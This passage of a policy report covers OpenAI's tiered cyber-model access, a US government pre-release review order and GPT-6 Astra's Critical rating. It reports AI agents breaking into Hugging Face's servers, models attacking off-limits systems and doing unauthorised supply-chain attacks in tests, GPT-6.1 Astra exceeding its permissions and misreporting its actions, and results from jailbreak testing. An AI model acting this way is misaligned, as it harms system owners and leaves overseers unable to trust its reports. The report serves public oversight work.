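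OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a few organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps with studying malware. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted.

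In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how its models handled requests about the same flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, at three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit. For an approved user, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared that attack too, and tested it on a practice server. OpenAI chose these examples itself, but they show what it meant each level to allow.

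The first GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more capable. The full version in June was also more capable. It turned 39.5% of the known flaws in the ExploitGym test into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also announced that security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike could build GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards into their own products. Their customers would benefit without using the model directly, so OpenAI would vet the companies, which would be responsible for their own customers.

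OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Blue and Red, on 10 August, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, had classifiers and trained refusals. Blue loosens the classifiers, and Red adds access to models trained to refuse less.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue barely raised the completion rate for this kind of work, which OpenAI does not intend it for. The post gives no similar figure for the everyday defensive requests that Blue is meant to help with.

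GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, followed on 5 November. It is OpenAI's first cyber model to be rated Critical. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that selected Red customers got it first and that OpenAI planned to offer it to the rest within weeks. The table shows the tiers that month, based mostly on OpenAI's help page.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Models | Permitted work | What stays blocked or forbidden |
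|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with standard safeguards | Code review, patching, planning defences | Exploits and other requests that the safeguards catch |
| Blue | Verified adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Checking reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, testing patches | Most advanced exploit work; attacks on live systems |
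| Red | Organisations with separate approval | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general models, including Astra | Exploit development, research into new flaws, attacking a system with its owner's permission | Work on systems the customer has no permission to test; some high-risk requests |
| Red, with approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | GPT-6 Cyber as well | The same work, with a stronger model | The same, and requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure |

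Blue does not reduce refusals on Astra or on several newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol. Its members must choose between a newer model with the standard safeguards and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members.

OpenAI also enforces the rules in the last column in different ways. In May it listed credential theft as something its safeguards would still block for approved users. In August it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a Mac tool that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can hold a person's logins. Such a tool could help a company test its own laptops or a criminal take over a stranger's accounts. At the Red tier, OpenAI depends heavily on the customer having permission to attack the target.

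### One applicant, step by step

A hospital group that wants to check its own software for flaws, for example, fills in a form about its security team, its planned work and the OpenAI account it will use. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the group's contact to verify the business. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that OpenAI then carries out its own checks and decides which tiers the group may use. It considers the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could improve security more widely. Signing a large contract does not guarantee approval.

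Every Daybreak control is off by default, so approval has no immediate effect. The owner of the hospital's API account turns on Blue for one project, such as an internal code scanner. Each project has its own key, a secret code that programs send with their requests. The hospital's patient chatbot uses a different project's key, so it keeps the standard safeguards.

A program can also set the level of safeguards for each request. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, a request that doesn't specify a level gets the standard safeguards, even in an approved project. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have to turn on a switch first. These controls are much finer than those in June, when OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for security work.

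If the hospital later wants to rehearse an attack on its own network, it needs separate approval for Red and must have staff log in through a system the hospital controls. Using GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and by default the model accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

A freelance researcher can normally get only Blue, and needs a paid plan, an identity check, and a physical security key (a small device used to log in). A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI also turns off logins by password or text message for these accounts. Otherwise, a criminal who could not pass the identity check might steal the account of someone who had. If the researcher turns these protections off, OpenAI can withdraw access, and the researcher has to verify their identity again and reapply.

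### How well does the vetting work?

In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In November, it said "thousands" of security professionals were taking part, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many it rejected, or how many approved accounts it later caught misusing its models. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how strict the verification is.

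OpenAI's verification process for individual Blue accounts has failed at least once because of a technical fault, according to the company's troubleshooting page. OpenAI apologised, removed access from the affected accounts, and told their owners how to reapply. It did not explain the fault or say how many accounts were affected. Since the owners had to be checked again, the fault had probably let some of them in without a proper check.

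Daybreak is not available in every region, and applicants whom OpenAI rejects have little recourse. Support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who got access. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it also means that a wrongly rejected researcher can't find out what to correct.

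Legitimate researchers have also complained about refusals. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Even vetted users of GPT-5.5-Cyber told OpenAI that it kept refusing them, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response. By November, some researchers said the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is strongest for freelancers, who cannot apply for Red.

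Alex Goller of the security company Illumio was more positive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, he called the tiers "a good first step" and said Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's investigators without frontier models. But Blue would have helped them only if they had joined before the attack, since a company has no time for a business check during an emergency. It also would not have prevented the refusals from Anthropic's models.

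OpenAI uses vetting to establish who a customer is and monitoring to see what the customer does afterwards. Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their data. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit these customers' access to its more permissive models, especially if they reached the models through another company's platform, where it could see less about the user and the purpose. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, so customers have to request it separately. Projects that use it with GPT-6 Cyber must generally also set up Private Safety Processing, which the onboarding guide does not explain. Anthropic chose a simpler rule for its Mythos-class models and kept all customers' traffic for 30 days.

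When OpenAI's monitoring detects suspicious activity, the company can block the answer, send the request to a weaker model, or take action against the account. It uses automated and human review, and considers how serious the activity is and whether it has happened before. OpenAI does not appear to have published a case of an approved Daybreak customer misusing the programme. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* quotes the company as seeing "more attempts" to use its models for harm, but the statement was not specific to Daybreak.

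Vetting customers also does not protect against a model that exceeds its instructions. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult hacking task in an environment with other services that are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had been offering to Red customers since August, attacked those services in 5.51% of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, and in none when OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment. These are OpenAI's own results, and the test resembles the incident that GPT-6 Cyber's training was meant to prevent, so the model may do less well in unfamiliar situations.

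### Does the same approach work in biology?

OpenAI uses similar vetting for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model it launched in April 2026 for business customers in the United States. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users. At launch, the model scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, only slightly above the public GPT-5.4's 0.732.

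In May, OpenAI then extended access to vetted biodefence developers and US government partners. By 11 September the model was available to eligible organisations worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI opened it to academic labs in October, and *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* invites them to apply as labs. Other users can still run OpenAI's life-sciences plugins with its ordinary models, according to Buntz's *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (2026).

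Legitimate users are easier to identify in biology than in security in that most serious biological research happens in institutions with laboratories, funders and safety officers. OpenAI can vet those institutions, but much security work happens outside them. OpenAI cites Linux Foundation and Harvard research on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Daybreak needs a way for individuals like these to get access.

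Checking whether an approved user stays within the permitted work is harder in biology than in security. A security tester can show a contract naming the computers they may attack, and OpenAI can compare the model's actions with it, but a biologist has no equivalent. A method for growing a virus works just as well outside the approved laboratory, and vetting an institution doesn't reveal the intentions of everyone who works there.

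OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that people who defend against biological threats need equally powerful tools. It is less clear that they need the dangerous functions as much as security workers do. Security workers write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check whether a patch works. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. A vaccine developer has to understand a virus but seldom needs to make a more dangerous one. Vaccines also take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches, so giving defenders a head start does less to offset the danger.

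OpenAI can therefore block the most dangerous biology requests, even from approved users, and hinder defenders less than it would by blocking all exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists biological and chemical safeguards in addition to trust-based access. The hard cases are skills that help both attackers and defenders, such as predicting how coronaviruses enter human cells, which one of the addendum's risk tests covers.

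## GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026: customers approved by the US government

OpenAI decides who may join Daybreak, but in June 2026 it let the US government approve the first customers for GPT-5.6, a new general model. Only about 20 organisations got access. Officials asked for this arrangement three weeks after President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models, while they were still working out how the reviews would run.

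### The order of 2 June

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of testing how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. Only hacking ability counts, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

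In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this can be interpreted as a mandatory licence or permit.

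The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers* describes them as coming before its public release. A developer releasing a model to partners on 1 September could give officials access from 2 August, and the order sets no date for opening the model to everyone else. The 30 days are a maximum rather than a required wait, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gave the government no authority to block a launch. In May, Trump abandoned an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, fearing that a long review would hold back AI development.

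Trump also told agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Patch distribution had become the bottleneck in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Another provision directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### About 20 customers

OpenAI began showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do before the government's 12 June order against Anthropic. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model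 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. The next day, Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information.

The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*) that, in the approval process, it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. Critics noted that there were no published criteria and no way to appeal. OpenAI did not name the customers publicly.

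The approved customers all had to be based in the United States, but their employees abroad could also use the models, according to The New Indian Express. This rule was looser than the nationality ban the government had imposed on Anthropic two weeks earlier. For example, a French engineer at an approved American bank could use GPT-5.6 but not Claude Fable 5.

Foreign companies and ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait. Most of the security teams in OpenAI's cyber programme also had to wait, so the government's list was much narrower than the company's.

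The limit also applied to all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the strongest; Terra, a mid-range model; and Luna, the cheapest. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already public, at half the price, so releasing it would probably have given the public little new ability. There was some reason for caution, because AI Central's *Held At The Door* reports that OpenAI rated all three models High for both hacking and biology. But under a more granular arrangement, OpenAI could have released Terra and Luna while officials kept testing Sol.

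The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, did the testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman told CNBC that reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them in a "collaborative back and forth", according to Quartz (2026). He also said OpenAI had made "many" changes to the models after these talks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026)). On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released all three models to the public.

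### Stricter than OpenAI's own rule

OpenAI's framework did not require it to limit which customers could use Sol. The company judged that Sol fell short of the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and a High rating doesn't require a short list of users. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol found flaws in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source software underlying Chrome, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. Sol did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested.

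OpenAI also gave a reason of its own for "a phased release", writing that tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*, the company had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would approve each customer or that it would start with only about 20. OpenAI might therefore have run some kind of preview anyway, probably a larger one with customers it chose.

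The government and OpenAI also judged the model by different standards. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Their concern was reasonable by that standard, since Sol roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench test while producing only about a third as much text. OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher, so a model can be as good at hacking as Mythos Preview without reaching it. But Anthropic had by then sold a model of that class to the public behind classifiers, so it was more useful to compare safeguards than capabilities.

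GPT-5.6 was trained to refuse some requests, and classifiers also checked its answers as it wrote them. In risky cases, the classifiers could pause an answer while a larger model read the whole conversation. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and hired outside experts to attack the safeguards by hand.

A preview for 20 approved organisations adds little to that evidence, because people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be on the list. It can show whether honest users run into too many refusals, which is one of the things OpenAI said it wanted to learn.

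### Who should choose the first users?

Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers" (TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people defending computer systems. The company complied with the request as the quickest route to a wide release.

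Three weeks earlier, Altman had written that the new order "gets the balance right". The order already gave officials a part in choosing trusted partners, so a government role in choosing customers should not have surprised him. But approving every customer is a much larger role than helping to pick a few defenders for early access.

There is a reasonable case for letting officials choose the customers. They know more than companies do about foreign spies and criminal groups, and a company has commercial reasons to put its biggest customers first. A developer is unlikely to prioritise a rural hospital, which is presumably why the order mentions hospitals. But because OpenAI didn't name its 20 customers, outsiders can't tell whether the government's involvement helped any such organisation.

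The main argument against it is the risk of favouritism. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned of "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration". Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic had sued. OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company, so the government was vetting the customers of a company it might partly own.

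The administration treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch rather than issuing an order that forced two models off the market. This could be favouritism, but the circumstances also differed. Fable was already on sale and someone had got past its safeguards, while OpenAI had kept officials informed from early on. Without written criteria, nobody outside the talks can check which explanation is right.

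The White House denies that it approved anything. When the limits ended, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The order does not require permission, but critics say the government required it in practice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme amounted to compulsory preapproval. The critics have the stronger argument, because although OpenAI was free to refuse, the order against Anthropic gave it good reason to fear similar treatment.

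Altman's distinction between testing models and choosing customers is useful. The government has a strong claim to do the testing, because it can use classified knowledge and has no product to sell. Its claim to choose individual customers is weaker, and it could achieve much of the same purpose by publishing criteria and letting companies apply them, with a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

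### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish the text. Officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others the next day. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who were briefed on it, including those who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

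According to these accounts, a covered model is closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two terms. Developers can submit a model for review for up to 30 days and should do so when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the government review it in a high-security environment that logs all access. The developer's employees would also have limited access during the review. If that is right, the review is stricter than OpenAI's rule for High models, which allows staff to use a model before release.

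The framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly avoids restricting them once they are released. One source said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. Smaller American developers worried that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

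Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, argued that a rulebook only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, said that governing AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

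In September, companies were still unsure how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models the reviews covered, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Reviews went ahead anyway, and OpenAI put its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, through one before release. Altman called it a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). By mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked whether it also stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

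Trump added two more voluntary or advisory arrangements that autumn. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord that calls for outside reviews and risk assessments but seems to have no legal force. On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

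The task force must report within 120 days, by about February 2027, on the risks of AI and what role the federal government should have in overseeing it. It is also reviewing how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). In October it told AI companies to report such incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

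### The procedure for a new model

Suppose the company that built Heron, the imaginary model that is good at finding security flaws, wants to release it in December 2026. The company must first judge, with little guidance, whether Heron is covered, and can ask officials if it is unsure. It can then submit a nearly finished version for up to 30 days of testing.

CAISI may well do some of that testing, as it did for GPT-5.6. The order never mentions CAISI, but the agency's role doesn't depend on it. CAISI has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A company without such an agreement may find it harder to work out whom to contact.

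If the testers raise concerns, the company decides whether to fix them. It can agree with officials on a list of first customers, as OpenAI did, or skip that step, and then it sets its own release date. The order gives officials no power to block Heron's release, whatever they find, but the Commerce Department could still try to use export controls, as it did against Anthropic. If the company planned to publish Heron's weights instead, the framework would not apply unless officials have since extended it.

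## GPT-6 Astra and its successors, August to November 2026

OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the request of government officials. It restricted its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, under its own rules. Astra was the first model the company rated Critical, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework, and it received the rating for its ability to break into computer systems. OpenAI released Astra to a few customers at a time in September and then cancelled the launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, it made the still more capable GPT-6.2 Astra available to paying subscribers from the first day.

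### What Critical means in cybersecurity

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many important, well-protected systems and write working exploits for them, including the most severe kind. A model also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can invent a new way of attacking a well-protected target and carry out the attack from start to finish.

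A model could meet either condition without the other. If a model were given the code of a popular browser and returned a web page that takes over any computer that opens it, that would be evidence of skill at writing exploits. A model told only to steal a drug company's research would have to find a way in, move from one machine to the next and recognise the right files. It might manage this by combining badly configured servers in a new way, without discovering any software flaws.

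Both conditions depend on words that OpenAI has to interpret, such as "many" and "hardened" (fitted with extra protections against attack). Its interpretations became important when it tested Astra.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI published no scores. Because it treats serious doubt as a reason to act, it tightened security immediately and kept testing.

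On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said without the earlier qualification that the model "meets" the threshold, and set out some of the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presented more evidence two days later.

Astra's most striking score, 100% on ExploitBench, was also its least informative. Claude Mythos Preview had gained full control on 21 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. The scoring is generous because a flaw counts as fully solved if any of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

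OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, too late for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI later put Astra's success rate on flaws from those months at 31.5% of attempts. That rate is a better indication of its ability than the perfect score.

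The tests closest to the wording of the threshold used real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, an opening instruction and some standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts watched for safety problems but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the official version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official one, which took another 12 hours. In a similar test on an operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to give an ordinary user's account full control.

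This is a clear advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had found flaws in browsers but never produced a complete working attack on its own. But OpenAI did not name the products because some copies might still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot check how well protected the products were.

Results from Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included a flaw that let anyone read and change data in a popular cloud database without logging in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

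The case for the Critical rating rests largely on OpenAI's own experiments with a browser and an operating system, which is weak evidence for the "many" in the rating's definition. The company could have argued that Astra fell just short, which would have spared it some work and delay. It chose the stricter reading instead, and a later test by the British government suggests that this was the right decision.

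### What the rating changed inside OpenAI

A Critical rating restricts a company's own use of a model as well as its customers' use, so in August OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and encrypted its stored copies. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. A model had to pass these tests before internal use, which began with a limited deployment and only later expanded to make the model more widely available to staff as a coding assistant.

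Some of the delay also came from a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and then resumed on a smaller scale. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI could not safely train a model with stronger hacking abilities on systems that a less capable model had escaped from.

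OpenAI's April 2025 rule required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards, but it stopped only the work that fell short of the safeguards it was then introducing. This looser response is defensible, since OpenAI was writing the missing rules as it went, and it was still more than its main rival, Anthropic, was doing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic had recently insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

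OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack systems of its own accord. It ran a test, much like the one it later gave GPT-6 Cyber, that put off-limits systems within the model's reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to add that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

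The caution was justified, because Astra had apparently got worse on one kind of misbehaviour, although it had improved on the kind OpenAI had just experienced. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute announced that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

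### The September launch

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, beginning with organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted security workers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and API customers would follow "in the coming days". The groups listed did not include free users.

The Daybreak organisations got earlier access to Astra, initially with the full set of public safeguards. OpenAI reserved the model's most advanced security functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to Daybreak Blue, the programme's broader tier. The ordinary version would review code for security problems but not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

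In the system card, OpenAI reports how often the model completed different kinds of security work with and without the Blue settings.

| Type of request | Astra, standard settings | Astra, Blue settings |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced work of the kind OpenAI reserves for Daybreak Red | Not given | 3.5% |

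With the Blue settings, Astra also completed every request to find, analyse or patch a flaw, all of which defenders need to do, and it still blocked the most dangerous work. But members of Blue were still waiting for the settings in November.

Paying subscribers were annoyed that they had to wait. Within hours of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. He promised to get Astra "in everyone's hands" as quickly as possible. Most subscribers had no plans to use Astra for hacking. OpenAI could have restricted only hacking requests, and by November it had largely moved to that approach.

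### Who gets refused

This approach works only if the model refuses the right requests even when users try to trick it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The improvement is real, but the test was bound to make Sol look weak because OpenAI built it from prompts that attacker programs had written to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI also tested the models without the classifiers it uses in its products, so neither figure describes ordinary use. To check that Astra had learned more than the tricks it was trained on, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker program that it had kept out of the training. About one prompt in twelve still got through.

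OpenAI also tested the whole system with the classifiers switched on. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies also searched for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

OpenAI also began to vary access based on how a customer behaves. If its systems classify an account as higher risk, Astra switches to a stricter setting and refuses most dual-use security requests, including many that it would accept from other accounts. OpenAI can also invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut the account off from advanced functions, or ban it. When an app runs on the API, OpenAI can restrict one of its users without shutting down the app, but only if the app's maker supplies an identifier for each user.

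Two customers could therefore pay the same price, send the same question on the same day, and get different answers because of what one of them had asked before. This form of control is more granular than a list of approved organisations, and much harder for a customer to see or challenge. OpenAI acknowledged that acting against whole accounts was "a coarse tool" and that its systems would flag some valuable defensive work.

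It also warned that the launch safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Astra might pause or stop during legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT, users could sometimes review what the model had done and let it continue, but through the API the task stopped.

On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High in cybersecurity and gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models, so customers who did not need Astra's full ability could use them with less friction.

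### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave users less reliable accounts of what it had done.

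Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to tidy up a customer database, and the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. A cautious agent would stop and ask. GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely to continue without asking, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so was unsafe. In some tests it then inaccurately reported what it had done, so the employee might never find out.

The fault was partly a side effect of an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or giving up before a task was finished. Customers want an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle it is allowed to remove, such as a bug, but persistence is dangerous when the obstacle is a permission the agent does not have. Jain said that finding the right balance was difficult.

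None of the methods OpenAI had used for GPT-6 Astra would have helped much. Approving customers in advance keeps a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it, but a well-intentioned hospital or bank would still have had an agent that exceeded its permissions. Vetted organisations may even have more to lose, because they give agents access to more valuable systems. OpenAI could have offered a version that only answered questions and could not use tools, but this would have made little sense for a model it had designed to handle complicated tasks with less human help and had meant to build into its coding tool, Codex.

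OpenAI decided instead to look for the cause and keep improving the underlying model. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol did go on sale, so they missed an upgrade but kept their existing service. On 29 September, the day after the announcement, OpenAI added a description of dots, its always-on agents, to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the older model they ran on.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: restricting the work instead of the customers

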